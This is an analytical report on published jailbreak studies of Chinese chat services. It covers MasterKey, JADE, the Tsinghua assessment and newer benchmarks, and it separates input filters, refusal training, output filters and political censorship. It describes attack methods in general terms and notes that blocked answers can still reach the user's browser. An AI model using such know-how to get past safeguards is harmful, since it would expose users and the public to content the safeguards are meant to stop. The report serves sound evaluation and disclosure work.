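# Published jailbreaks of Chinese commercial chat models: disclosure, reporting and repair

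## The services, the attacks and what counts as a fix

A jailbreak is an input that makes a chat model produce content its developer meant it to refuse. Since 2023, researchers in China and abroad have published jailbreaks of many of the best-known Chinese chat models, mostly in academic papers and sometimes in reports from security firms or government institutes. Developers learn about faults from these publications, and everyone else gets evidence of how well a product's safeguards work, though the quality of that evidence varies widely.

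How much a publication is worth depends on what the researchers tested, how they reported the result, whom they told, what the developer said and what changed afterwards. It is easy to get wrong what was tested and what changed, because one brand name covers several different things. "Qwen" can mean a phone app, a paid programming interface, or a set of files running on a researcher's own server, and the safeguards differ in each.

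### The developers and their products

Baidu, the search company, opened ERNIE Bot (in Chinese, Wenxin Yiyan) to invited testers in March 2023 and to the public that August. In 2024 it renamed the Chinese app Wenxiaoyan, so one product can appear in the literature under three names. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, long argued that only closed models made commercial sense, but in early November 2026 the company published the weights (the model's parameters) of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, as ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) reports. A base model has learned to continue text and little else. Developers add chat behaviour and refusals in a later stage called post-training. TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026) reports that the first post-trained version, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, went live on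 Baidu's developer platform Qianfan on 11 November. Its weights followed on 24 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026). In under three weeks, "ERNIE 5.5" could refer to base weights, a hosted chat model or post-trained weights. A harmful answer from the base weights is weak evidence of a jailbreak, because a base model normally has no refusal training to defeat.

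Alibaba's Qwen, launched in 2023 as Tongyi Qianwen, is the model family that outside developers most often build on, because Alibaba has published the weights of so many versions. However, Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed when it launched the model on 16 November 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Qatar Day's *Alibaba Launches New Qwen4-Max AI Model with Advanced Coding Capabilities* (2026) adds that Alibaba plans a smaller version and claims to have strengthened the safety measures in its latest models. The claim doesn't include any specific measures, so nobody can test it against a particular attack.

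Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, called its first chat models ChatGLM and its later ones GLM. It announced GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026. Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026) lists access through a coding subscription, the ZCode development tool and the Z.ai chat site. The programming interface, or API, which researchers need to send hundreds of test queries automatically, was still to come. *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026) reports that Zhipu's management expected to release a much larger model, GLM-5.5, in December. At that pace, a model can be superseded before a paper about it has passed peer review.

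Moonshot AI makes Kimi. It released its current flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as a hosted product on 23 October 2026 and as downloadable weights on 4 November. DeepSeek released its chat app in January 2025, and its main model is now V4.1-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026) notes that anyone may download that model under the permissive MIT licence. DeepSeek released an updated version, V4.1-Flash-1017, on its website, app and developer platform on 17 October, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*.

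Four more names recur in the literature. Doubao is the assistant of ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin. SenseTime, which became known for image recognition, offers SenseChat, which runs on its SenseNova models. More than ten chip companies had adapted a recent SenseNova model, SenseNova Loop-9B, to their hardware by 23 November 2026, according to Yicai's *AI进化速递* (2026). Baichuan published several small open-weight models in 2023, which researchers could download and attack. MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong, sells chat products and model access.

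### Hosted services and open-weight models

A hosted service is a model that its developer runs and users reach through an app, website or API. An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published, so anyone can run or alter a copy. Most of the companies above offer both, often under the same name, but a result on one may not hold for the other, for several reasons.

A hosted service runs software around the model that a download doesn't include. When DeepSeek's R1 model was new, users of the hosted version saw answers on political subjects appear on screen and then vanish, replaced by a stock line. The downloaded weights came without that mechanism. (Political filtering is a separate matter from safety, though companies may use the same software for both.) So a researcher who jailbreaks a downloaded copy hasn't yet shown that the attack works on the company's app. Likewise,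 if the app blocks an attack, the block may come entirely from the surrounding software, and the model may answer when run on its own.

The cloud version and the downloadable version may not be the same model. In August 2026 Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max nine days after the cloud version. The download lacks the mode that answers directly instead of reasoning first. It also lacks image input, so an attack that relies on a picture cannot run on it.

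Some companies release altered copies of Chinese models. The American company Abacus AI, for example, built a Qwen derivative that answers requests without content restrictions. Harmful output from such a derivative is not evidence about Alibaba's safeguards, because someone deliberately removed them. Third-party hosting also affects what a test shows, though less obviously. Moonshot's licence lets other companies sell access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, but requires a separate agreement once their revenue passes 20 million dollars a year, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A tester who buys access from a reseller gets Moonshot's model with the reseller's filters, or with none. If those filters failed, the report should go to the reseller rather than Moonshot.

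Some safeguards remain in place when a model's weights are released. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. Unlike a refusal, this lowers what the model can do, and a jailbreak cannot draw out skill that the model never acquired. The reduction is modest, however. Metro Libre reports that, by the company's own figures, the released model solves 81% of the problems in a hard security benchmark, against 90.5% for a version without the restriction.

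Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reports that Zhipu has promised to release the weights of GLM-5.4 once it completes its safety hardening, but has set no date. Xataka suspects that the motive is partly commercial, because users have to pay for a subscription in the meantime. That may be true, but safety also helps explain the delay. Publishing weights is hard to undo, and the developer can no longer put a filter in front of the model afterwards, so it has good reason to finish the work inside the model first.

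### Four layers that can stop an answer

Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. A separate input filter checks the user's message, and a separate output filter checks the model's answer. Through the account system, a company can also slow down, suspend or ban a user who keeps setting off the filters.

To see how the four layers differ, suppose a bookshop's chat assistant must never reveal the murderer in a detective novel, and a customer asks for the name in a roundabout way. Any of the layers can stop the exchange.

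| Layer | What happens | What the customer sees | Time to change it | Present in a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The check flags the question before the model receives it | A fixed line, almost at once | Hours | No |
| Refusal training | The model receives the question and declines | A refusal that mentions this book, worded differently on each try | Weeks or months | Yes |
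| Output filter | The model writes the name and the check catches it | Text that appears and vanishes, or a fixed line after a pause | Hours | No |
| Account penalty | The service counts flagged questions and suspends the customer | Harmless questions fail as well | Hours | No |

What the customer sees can suggest whether the model or a filter blocked an answer, but it doesn't prove it. A model trained to refuse in one fixed sentence can look like a filter, and if a service holds back its text until the output check has finished, the customer never sees an answer vanish. Account penalties can also distort a measurement. If the bookshop suspends a tester after the fortieth question, all the remaining questions fail, and the assistant looks safer than it is.

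Simple changes, such as a new blocking rule, a stricter threshold or a banned account, take only hours. Many filters are small trained models, and retraining one takes longer. Quick changes also tend to be crude. The bookshop could quickly block every message that contains the novel's title, but then it couldn't tell a customer what the book costs.

To change what the model itself declines, a developer has to train it further, test that nothing else has broken, and release the new version. Recent release dates give a rough idea of how long this takes. DeepSeek released an update it described as minor on 17 October, 37 days after V4.1-Flash. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which it described at launch as K3 with substantially more post-training, about three months after Kimi K3. Neither company presented its update as the repair of a reported jailbreak, and a narrow repair might take less time.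 Even so, if a developer announces the day after a report that it has "fixed the model", it has most likely changed a filter.

On a hosted service, the retrained model replaces the old one, but downloaded copies stay the same until whoever runs them chooses to replace them.

### Measuring an attack, reporting it and fixing it

Papers report the strength of an attack as its attack success rate, the percentage of test queries that produced prohibited content, as judged by people or another model.

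For a hosted service, the attack success rate depends on all the layers together. In an invented example, a tester sends 100 attack messages to a service. The input filter stops half, so 50 reach the model. The model answers 60% of those, producing 30 harmful answers. The output filter catches 18 of them and 12 get through, for an attack success rate of 12%. The tester then runs the same 100 messages on the downloaded weights with no filters. If the model still answers 60% of the messages it receives, the attack success rate is 60%. Both figures are correct and might appear beside the same model name, even though one is five times the other.

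If the developer then tightens the output filter so that only 3 of the 30 harmful answers pass, the rate on the service drops from 12% to 3%. That is a real improvement for the people who use it, but the rate for the weights themselves is still 60%.

A fix is a change after which the reported attack, and close variants of it, succeed measurably less often. The variants matter because a filter can block only the exact wording in a paper. If the published messages now succeed 3% of the time and lightly reworded ones still succeed 12% of the time, the developer has blocked the published wording but left the underlying weakness in place. The success rate doesn't have to reach zero, and the change can be made at any layer. The definition does require stating whether the fix applies to the app, the API, the next set of weights, or all of them.

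In coordinated disclosure, researchers tell the developer about a weakness privately and allow time for a fix before they publish. They usually report it to the company's security response centre, which receives vulnerability reports and sometimes pays for them, though Chinese rules also affect where a report may go. A fair waiting period depends on the layer that needs fixing. A few days is plenty for a filter rule but far too short for a training run. If the model's weights are open, waiting gives the developer time to improve the next release and to warn companies that host the current one, but it does not repair the copies already in circulation.

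A replay test repeats a published test on a later version to find out whether anything changed. The result is harder to interpret when the later version is a different model under the old name. In September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) announced that requests for its older V4-Flash would temporarily go to V4.1-Flash, and that from 14 September all requests for V4-Pro would go there too, until V4.1-Pro launched. A researcher who broke V4-Pro in August and repeated the test in October with the same code would have been testing V4.1-Flash. A lower success rate would show that DeepSeek now served a more resistant model under the V4-Pro name, but not that anyone had repaired V4-Pro itself. Downloaded copies of V4-Pro would be as vulnerable as before.

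DeepSeek at least announced that switch. On 8 November, *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), a post on the news portal ifeng, reported that the hosted V4 Pro had passed 32 of a developer's 50 private tasks, up from 24 for the August version. The post concluded that DeepSeek had quietly begun serving the unreleased V4.1 Pro. That may be right, but if the September routing was still in force and the developer used the API, V4.1-Flash or its October update was answering his requests, which would explain the gain without a secret release. One person's results on 50 tasks aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

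## Establishing what was tested and how strong the result is

An attack success rate depends on the test questions as well as on the model. *JailBench* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT on six Chinese-language safety test sets. ChatGPT gave prohibited content in 1.63% of cases on the mildest set and in 73.86% on the researchers' own. A newspaper could truthfully report either figure as ChatGPT's failure rate on Chinese safety tests.

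To know what a published rate describes, a reader needs seven items from the paper.

| Item | What to write down | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The exact model or service, and whether anyone had altered it | A derivative may lack the developer's safeguards |
| Version | The model's number or release date | Developers replace hosted models under the same name |
| Dates | The first and last day of testing | A company can change a filter within hours |
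| Access route | App, website, API, reseller or downloaded copy | Each route has its own filters, or none |
| Questions | How many, who wrote them, and which ones the researchers discarded | Keeping only the questions that worked raises the rate |
| Judge | People or a model, and the rule for calling an answer harmful | A loose rule counts answers that a strict rule would pass |
| Repeats | How often the researchers sent each message, and how they combined the replies | A model may refuse a message once and answer it a minute later |

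When researchers send each message more than once, the success rate they report can depend heavily on how they count the replies. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of giving a harmful reply each time it receives a message. If researchers send each message five times and count every reply separately, they will report about 10%. If they count a message as a success when any of the five replies is harmful, they will report about 41%, because the chance of five refusals in a row is 59%.

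### The ERNIE test in MasterKey

In *MASTERKEY*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023), mostly from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, trained a language model to write jailbreak prompts and tried them on commercial chatbots. The introduction lists five targets: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Baidu's ERNIE. It also mentions 850 generated prompts and an average success rate of 21.58%. It does not make clear that ERNIE was tested with only 20 prompts, or that the 21.58% works out as the average for the other four services alone.

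For a preliminary study, the researchers sent 68,000 queries to those four services, using jailbreak prompts already in circulation. They left ERNIE out partly because few such prompts existed in Chinese and a simple translation might have made them less effective. They had also found that repeated failed attempts on ERNIE led to account suspension, which ruled out a long series of trials. The account penalty therefore protected Baidu's service but also limited the evidence about it. When a Chinese product is missing from a comparison, the testers may have been unable to keep an account open, so its absence doesn't show how well it resists jailbreaks.

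The researchers later ran a small test on ERNIE anyway. They translated 20 of their generated prompts into Chinese and combined them with 20 prohibited questions, which makes 400 different messages. The questions covered illegal activity, harmful content, privacy and adult content. Deng and colleagues report a success rate of 6.45%, using the formula

$$Q = \frac{S}{T}$$

where S is the number of successful queries and T is the number of all queries. They counted a query as successful if the chatbot produced an answer to the prohibited question, whether or not the answer was accurate. For the main experiments they also give the share of prompts that succeeded at least once. On that measure, a prompt that works on one question out of 20 counts the same as a prompt that works on all 20, so the two rates are not comparable.

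Any rate from a sample is an estimate. A confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved it. For a measured rate p and n independent queries, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With p = 0.0645 and n = 400, the standard error is about 0.0123 and the margin of error about 2.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4% to 9%.

That is the most favourable reading, because the 400 queries reuse the same 20 prompts and 20 questions, so they are not independent. If one prompt worked on all 20 questions and the other 19 prompts had six successes between them, the total would be 26 successes in 400, or 6.5%. With a useless prompt in place of the good one, the rate would have been 1.5%. This kind of dependence is likely here, since Deng and colleagues suggest that a handful of very effective prompts accounted for much of the success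 on the other chatbots.

Statisticians allow for such clustering by dividing the number of queries by a "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of queries that share a prompt and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ were 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, the design effect would be 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 400 queries would then provide about as much information as 83 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 1% and 12%. Deng and colleagues give no results by prompt for ERNIE, so outsiders can't work out ρ.

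The 6.45% figure cannot come from one complete pass through the 400 messages, because 6.45% of 400 is 25.8, which is not a whole number. It is most likely an average over several passes. Deng and colleagues say in their general settings that they repeated each experiment five times, and 129 successes in 2,000 queries is exactly 6.45%. They don't say whether they did so for ERNIE, though, and an incomplete pass is also possible, since 24 successes in 372 queries rounds to 6.45%.

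Even if the researchers sent 2,000 queries, it would be wrong to use n = 2,000 in the formula. Repeating a message shows how consistently ERNIE responds to it but gives no information about prompts outside the sample.

The description of the ERNIE test gives no model version or date, which makes the test hard to repeat. The result supports only the claim that some version of ERNIE answered a small share of translated attacks in 2023. It doesn't show that ERNIE was safer than Bard (14.51%) or Bing Chat (13.63%), because those two were tested on far more prompts, in the original English.

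### JADE and the choice of questions

A few months later, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a rate twelve times as high. Zhang, Pan and Yang (2023), in *JADE*, tested six commercial Chinese services between 1 and 10 September 2023: ByteDance's Doubao, Baidu's ERNIE Bot, Zhipu's ChatGLM, SenseTime's SenseChat, Baichuan's chat service and MiniMax's ABAB. They reworded harmful questions to make the grammar more complicated without changing the meaning. Starting from 50 seed questions, they got unsafe answers 77.5% of the time on average, with a range from 56% for the most resistant service to 90% for the least resistant. *JADE* gives the rate for unaltered seed questions as about 10% in one passage and about 20% in another.

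The test dates are clear and the judging was careful. A language model sorted the answers first, then three people checked them and decided by majority vote. They counted an answer as unsafe if any part of it was unsafe, even if the service had added a warning. The versions tested are less clear. Zhang and colleagues name a model only for MiniMax (abab5.5-chat) and list just "Web UI" for the other services, so the results for those services cover whatever combination of model and filters each company was running behind its website during those ten days.

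The 77.5% is easy to misread because every question in the final test had already drawn an unsafe answer from one model in the group. Zhang and colleagues ran their rewording tool against that model first, collected the questions that succeeded, and then put them to the other models.

Testing a service only on questions that another service answered can inflate its reported jailbreak rate. Suppose two invented services, A and B, each answer 100 questions from the same pool of 1,000 reworded questions, a rate of 10%. A tester then sends B only the 100 that A answered. If the two services have unrelated weaknesses, B will answer about 10 of them. If they share most of their weaknesses, B might answer 75, and the tester will report 75% for a service that refuses nine in ten questions from the full pool.

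This is a selection effect, because the way researchers choose their questions changes the rate even though the service stays the same. Questions that got past one of the six services usually got past the rest, so JADE's 77.5% is good evidence that the services shared weaknesses in September 2023. It is weak evidence of how often a reworded question would get through, because the count left out wordings that had already failed. Whether the average includes the model that supplied the questions matters less, since the other five would average about 75% even if that model was the one at 90%.

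A side test in the same paper illustrates how many failed queries a per-question success rate can leave out. Zhang and colleagues ran their tool on eight seed questions against ChatGLM2-6B, a small open-weight model. The tool succeeded on all eight, needing between three and six queries for each question and 32 in total. Its success rate was therefore 100% counted by question, but 25% (eight out of 32) counted by query, as in MasterKey.

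Fifty questions per service is also a small sample. If we treat the questions as independent, the 95% interval is about 42% to 69% for the 56% rate and about 79% to 96% for the 90% rate. These are Wilson intervals, which use a variant of the formula above that is more reliable for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%. The gap between those two services is probably real, but a gap of ten points between two others could easily be chance.

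The average also fails the whole-number check, since six services with 50 questions each would give 300 answers, and 77.5% of 300 is 232.5. JADE's figure for four English-language models does match a whole number, 238 unsafe answers out of 320. Perhaps some of the Chinese services received a different number of questions, or somebody rounded the average. The discrepancy is tiny, but it is a reason to ask for the raw counts before using the average in further calculations.

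Liu and colleagues selected prompts even more strictly for JailBench, combining the 20 most effective of over 1,000 jailbreak prompts with 540 questions. Across 13 models, the average attack success rate rose from 3.19% on plain questions to 58.95%. The Chinese models among the 13 were small open-weight ones such as Qwen2-7B, so the result doesn't carry over to any company's app. A test set made this way is useful to a developer looking for weaknesses, but it exaggerates how often an ordinary attack works.

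### Tsinghua's 2023 assessment

The way researchers pay for test prompts can also favor prompts that work. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models*, hired crowd workers to write prompts and paid them double for any that triggered an unsafe answer. This selected for successful prompts less strongly than JADE did, since unsuccessful prompts could still earn the basic pay.

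The team, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, collected about 8,900 prompts. About 6,100 covered eight everyday scenarios: insults, discrimination, crime, sensitive topics, physical harm, mental health, privacy and property, and ethics. The other 2,800 covered six kinds of "instruction attack", such as role play or attempts to override the original instruction. The researchers published about a quarter of the prompts and kept the rest private, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test.

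Each model gave one reply to each prompt. The researchers then used InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, to judge whether each reply was safe. They had considered using ChatGPT, but it sometimes refused to deal with such material. A model's score in a category is its percentage of safe replies, and its overall score is the unweighted average of its 14 category scores. A higher score means more safe replies, the opposite of an attack success rate.

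ChatGPT came first on the leaderboard for the public prompts, with 98.4. The larger version of Zhipu's ChatGLM scored 96.9 and the smaller one 96.8. MiniChat, which the researchers' own group had produced with a company, came fourth with 92.2. Some of the smaller Chinese models did much worse, such as ChatYuan, which scored 48.9. Under instruction attacks alone, ChatGPT scored 98.1, the larger ChatGLM 94.2 and MiniChat 85.7.

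Sun and colleagues conclude that every model scored lower under attack than in the everyday scenarios. But in their leaderboard results for the public prompts, six of the 12 models listed scored higher under attack. All six were weak models with overall scores below 60, and they included base models such as OpenAI's original davinci. An attack designed to get past refusals makes little difference to a model that seldom refuses. The conclusion holds for the stronger models, which are closest to a commercial product.

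The ChatGLM results show how much test design can matter. In the Tsinghua test, the larger ChatGLM of March 2023 gave unsafe replies to about 6% of the attacks. In JADE, six months later, Zhipu's ChatGLM service gave unsafe replies at least 56% of the time. Zhipu may have changed the model in between, and the attacks were different. But the way the prompts were selected could by itself explain much of the gap, because every JADE question had already worked once, while the Tsinghua set included prompts that had never worked on any model.

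### Newer tests of hosted services

The companies replaced the models in the 2023 studies long ago, so those rates are out of date. More recent figures come from *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and partner institutions. In one part, the researchers asked 18 models general safety questions in six categories, first directly and then using five jailbreak methods. The table shows results for some of the Chinese models.

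| Model | Unsafe answers to direct questions | Unsafe answers under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 0.67% | 3.93% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 2.00% | 4.60% |
| Qwen3-Max (January 2026) | 0.33% | 11.07% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.33% | 18.00% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.33% | 0.73% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.00% | 2.40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.33% | 9.60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.67% | 45.33% |

ByteDance and Alibaba had not published the weights of the two Doubao models or Qwen3-Max, so those three results must come from hosted versions. The Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models are open-weight, so their results may come from a hosted service or a downloaded copy.

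The whole-number check can also be applied here. Nearly all the category results behind these averages are multiples of 2% for direct questions and of 0.4% under attack, which fits 50 questions in each of six categories, or 300 direct queries per model and 1,500 under attack. If so, GLM-4.7 gave nine unsafe answers to 300 direct questions and 36 to 1,500 attacks. Its rate was slightly lower under attack, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The rise for Doubao under attack from version 1.6 to 1.8, from 59 unsafe answers to 69, could also be due to chance.

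Other differences are far too large for that. Kimi K2 gave unsafe answers to 18% of attacks, and its successor, K2.5, to fewer than 1%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a variant tuned for long reasoning, failed almost five times as often as the standard V3.2. A rate reported for "Kimi" or "DeepSeek-V3.2" without the exact version would be almost useless.

Tong and colleagues also show that failure rates depend heavily on the subject of the questions. In a separate set about hazards in biology, chemistry, medicine and other sciences, Doubao-Seed-1.6 failed on 25.71% of questions asked directly, without a jailbreak, compared with 0.67% in the general set. Kimi K2.5, which looks almost immune in the table, failed on 26.69% of the science questions, also without a jailbreak.

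Yang, Huang and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Security Evaluation Framework for Chinese Large Language Models* (2025), compared Alibaba's commercial Qwen-plus with four small open-weight models. They sent about 300 simple prompts per category, then strengthened the prompts that had failed and tried again. Qwen-plus was the most resistant overall, though in individual cases a strengthened prompt worked after it had refused the simple one. The paper describes Qwen-plus's performance in words and shows its rates only in heatmaps, so it offers few figures to quote for the one hosted product tested.

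Their second-round results also need careful reading, because that round retries only the prompts that failed in the first. In a hypothetical test, 20 of 100 simple prompts succeed, and the tester strengthens the other 80. If half of those then succeed, the second-round success rate is 50%, but 60 of the original 100 questions have produced a harmful answer in one of the two rounds. Neither 50% nor 60% is the success rate for a single message.

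Comparing these newer rates with JADE's 77.5% cannot show that Chinese services have become safer, because the models, questions, attacks and judges all changed. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, gives the same warning about two editions of its own test. In the new edition, attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase of 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 points in the earlier edition. The researchers decline to call the smaller increase direct evidence of progress because they had replaced the models, questions, attacks and method of judging.

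Two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps in the new edition, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain questions. The attack wording itself may have made them more likely to refuse. A model with a negative gap can still be unsafe, because it may answer many harmful questions when asked directly.

Comparisons between versions are more reliable when the questions stay the same. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested several DeepSeek models on the same 96 jailbreak queries. The success rate was 66.7% for V3-0324, 39.6% for R1-0528, 34.4% for V3.1 and 25.0% for V3.1 in its reasoning mode. With 96 queries, each rate has a margin of error of nine or ten points, so the fall from 66.7% to 25.0% is much larger than chance would produce, but the difference between 39.6% and 34.4% could be due to chance. The queries were selected from a larger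 pool in two stages of filtering, so the fall applies to those particular attacks. Only a replay test with close variants could show whether DeepSeek had fixed the underlying weakness.

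## Telling safety safeguards from political-content filters

In many Chinese test sets, the word "unsafe" covers two kinds of answer. Some unsafe answers could help a person commit a crime, hurt somebody or expose private information. Others break China's rules on political content, and may be accurate. If a paper combines the two in one success rate, its readers can't tell how well the service protects the public.

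*R1dacted* (2025), a study of DeepSeek's R1, calls refusals of harmful requests "global censorship" because developers everywhere refuse much the same ones. It uses "local censorship" for restrictions that follow one developer's political or organisational line. Few people would call a chatbot's refusal to explain bomb-making censorship, so "harm safeguard" and "political filter" are clearer terms.

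### One score for two things

Zhang and colleagues sorted JADE's questions into four categories based on Chinese regulations: crime, tort (civil wrongs against another person), bias and "core values". The last refers to the official "core socialist values" that Chinese law requires chat services to uphold. JADE's summary table pools all four categories, and only a chart shows them separately. The 77.5% average therefore mixes help with crime and breaches of political rules in proportions that can't be worked out from the average alone.

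The mix of general safety and political questions in a test can determine which model looks safest. Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *A Chinese Dataset for Evaluating the Safeguards in Large Language Models*, put 3,042 Chinese questions to five downloadable models. About a third were harmless and only sounded risky. Most of the set covered general harms, such as illegal activity, privacy and false medical information. The other 316 questions covered "region-specific" matters: politics, disputed history, regional and racial issues, social concerns, and law and human rights.

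| Model | Unsafe answers to 2,726 general questions | Unsafe answers to 316 region-specific questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 21 | 25 | 46 |
| Baichuan-13B | 25 | 37 | 62 |
| ChatGLM3 | 22 | 50 | 72 |
| Xverse-13B | 28 | 50 | 78 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 15 | 113 | 128 |

LLaMA-2, from the American company Meta, gave the fewest unsafe answers to the general questions but ranked last overall. The region-specific questions made up a tenth of the test but produced 71% of all unsafe answers. The five models were close on general harms, and some of the gaps, such as 15 against 21, could easily be due to chance.

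The judging rules explain much of LLaMA-2's result. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 assess each answer using a list of questions. For region-specific topics, they told GPT-4 to take China's official position, then asked whether it would view the statement favourably, whether publication might disturb social stability, and whether a Chinese official could suitably say it. A truthful account of a disputed event could fail all three tests. Even the general categories don't fully separate safety from politics, because several of their lists included a question about whether an answer might break government policy. Two of the researchers also checked 366 answers by hand and found that GPT-4 did no better than guessing on the harmful ones, so the exact counts are uncertain, though the gap between 25 and 113 is wide.

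In 2023 Deng and colleagues compared the usage policies of OpenAI, Bard, Bing Chat and Baidu's ERNIE, and tested enforcement with five questions for each of ten prohibited uses. All four services banned illegal use, harmful or abusive content, adult content and privacy violations, and enforced those bans. Only ERNIE's policy expressly barred content harmful to national security and unity, and ERNIE enforced that ban too. ERNIE also declined questions about political campaigning, although its policy didn't list it. OpenAI's policy did list campaigning, but its chatbots answered the questions.

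Deng and colleagues tested jailbreaks only against the four bans that all the services shared. Their result for ERNIE therefore covers only harm safeguards, while JADE's result for ERNIE includes political content. This is another reason not to compare the two results.

### Where five services block political questions

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, from the University of Michigan and the University of California at Berkeley, made the most detailed public measurement of the political filters. They presented it in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They tested the websites of Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen from 9 to 16 March 2025. With three specialists in Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 politically sensitive questions and put each one in English, Simplified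 Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They asked each of the 240 versions five times per service, always in a new chat with web search on.

A program typed the questions into each website at human speed and saved what appeared on the page. Meanwhile the researchers recorded and decrypted the data passing between their own browser and the company's servers. They used both records to determine the stage at which a block had happened. They counted an input block if the service refused before searching or writing anything, a search block if it had started a search but sent no part of an answer, and an output block if some or all of an answer reached the browser and the page then removed it or cut it short.

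DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi returned error messages that identified a content filter, so those classifications are firm. For Baidu-Chat and Doubao, the researchers had to infer most blocks from other signs, such as a pop-up suggesting a change of subject.

| Service | Model tested | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 | Most common stage, with its share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Lightning Mode | 186 | Output, 79% |
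| Kimi | Kimi-1.0 | 117 | Output, 53% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 88 | Output, 62% |
| Qwen | Qwen-2.5-Max | 62 | Input, 74% |
| Doubao | Doubao | 14 | Input, 89% |

These totals count a question as blocked if any of its five attempts was blocked. Baidu-Chat blocked 78% of the questions at least once but only 504 of 1,200 attempts, or 42%. Kimi blocked 384 attempts and DeepSeek 230. The paper gives 143 as the number of DeepSeek's input blocks, which looks like an error, because elsewhere it assigns 62.2% of DeepSeek's 230 blocks, or 143, to the output stage.

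Two of the services often blocked attempts during the search stage. Kimi blocked 121 after fetching search results, while Baidu-Chat blocked 69 after fetching results and 38 before any arrived.

If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at input once, it did so all five times. All four blocked a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 in both Simplified and Traditional Chinese. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions in both scripts but a largely different set in English.

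Of the 349 questions that triggered an output block at least once, only 29 did so on every attempt. A model words its answer differently each time, so the filter has different text to check. The 29 were mostly questions that are hard to answer without using a sensitive term. For example, DeepSeek regularly blocked its own answer to "Who is the leader of China?" because the answer contained Xi Jinping's name. That block is clearly political, but on screen it may look the same as a harm safeguard.

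### What reached the user's computer

All five services sent part or all of the answer to the user's computer before an output block took effect. At DeepSeek and Qwen, blocked answers were on average almost as long as unblocked ones, and Baidu-Chat sent the whole text while its page displayed as little as a word or two. Kimi's blocked answers were less complete. When a service blocked an answer after a search, the links had already arrived too. Kimi returned an average of 27 links per question and Qwen about five. People in mainland China cannot normally open several of the websites that the services returned most often, including Wikipedia and the New York Times.

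A tester who saves only the text on the screen will record a blocked answer, even if the data received contains most of that answer. If a company's harm filter works at the same point, the attack success rate in a jailbreak test could vary greatly depending on which of the two the tester records. Ablove and colleagues asked only political questions, so their results don't show that dangerous instructions leak in this way.

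Ablove and colleagues found 57 refusals across four services that came from the models themselves rather than the filters. DeepSeek accounted for 36 of them, and the block counts exclude all 57. Each refusal used one of a few fixed sentences, much as a filter would. These trained refusals were less reliable than input blocks, appearing in three out of five attempts on average.

A political restriction can also shape an answer without blocking it. When the researchers asked Qwen five times why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had lost his post, it described a normal rotation of officials once and cited his dismissal and the reports of an affair the other four times. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which tested three Chinese chatbots with over 100 prompts, found that DeepSeek refused most often and most plainly, while ERNIE and Qwen gave longer answers that were sometimes misleading.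 Euronews (2026) reports on another study in which DeepSeek's answers to political questions were inaccurate 22% of the time, compared with at most 10% for non-Chinese models. Counting blocked answers would miss these misleading and inaccurate ones, as would a safety test that treats the official line as safe.

The services changed while the researchers were studying them. Ablove and colleagues list several changes in their conference slides: Alibaba opened Qwen to the public after first offering it only through a business console, Baidu-Chat began hosting DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, and Kimi started accepting Google logins. They also warn that the leaks may not last. None of the listed changes repaired a filter, and a single week of measurements can't show whether blocking became stricter or looser. Baidu's hosting of DeepSeek models complicates reporting, because a gap in Baidu's filter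 and a gap in DeepSeek's refusal training could now appear in the same chat window.

### A repaired filter and an unchanged model

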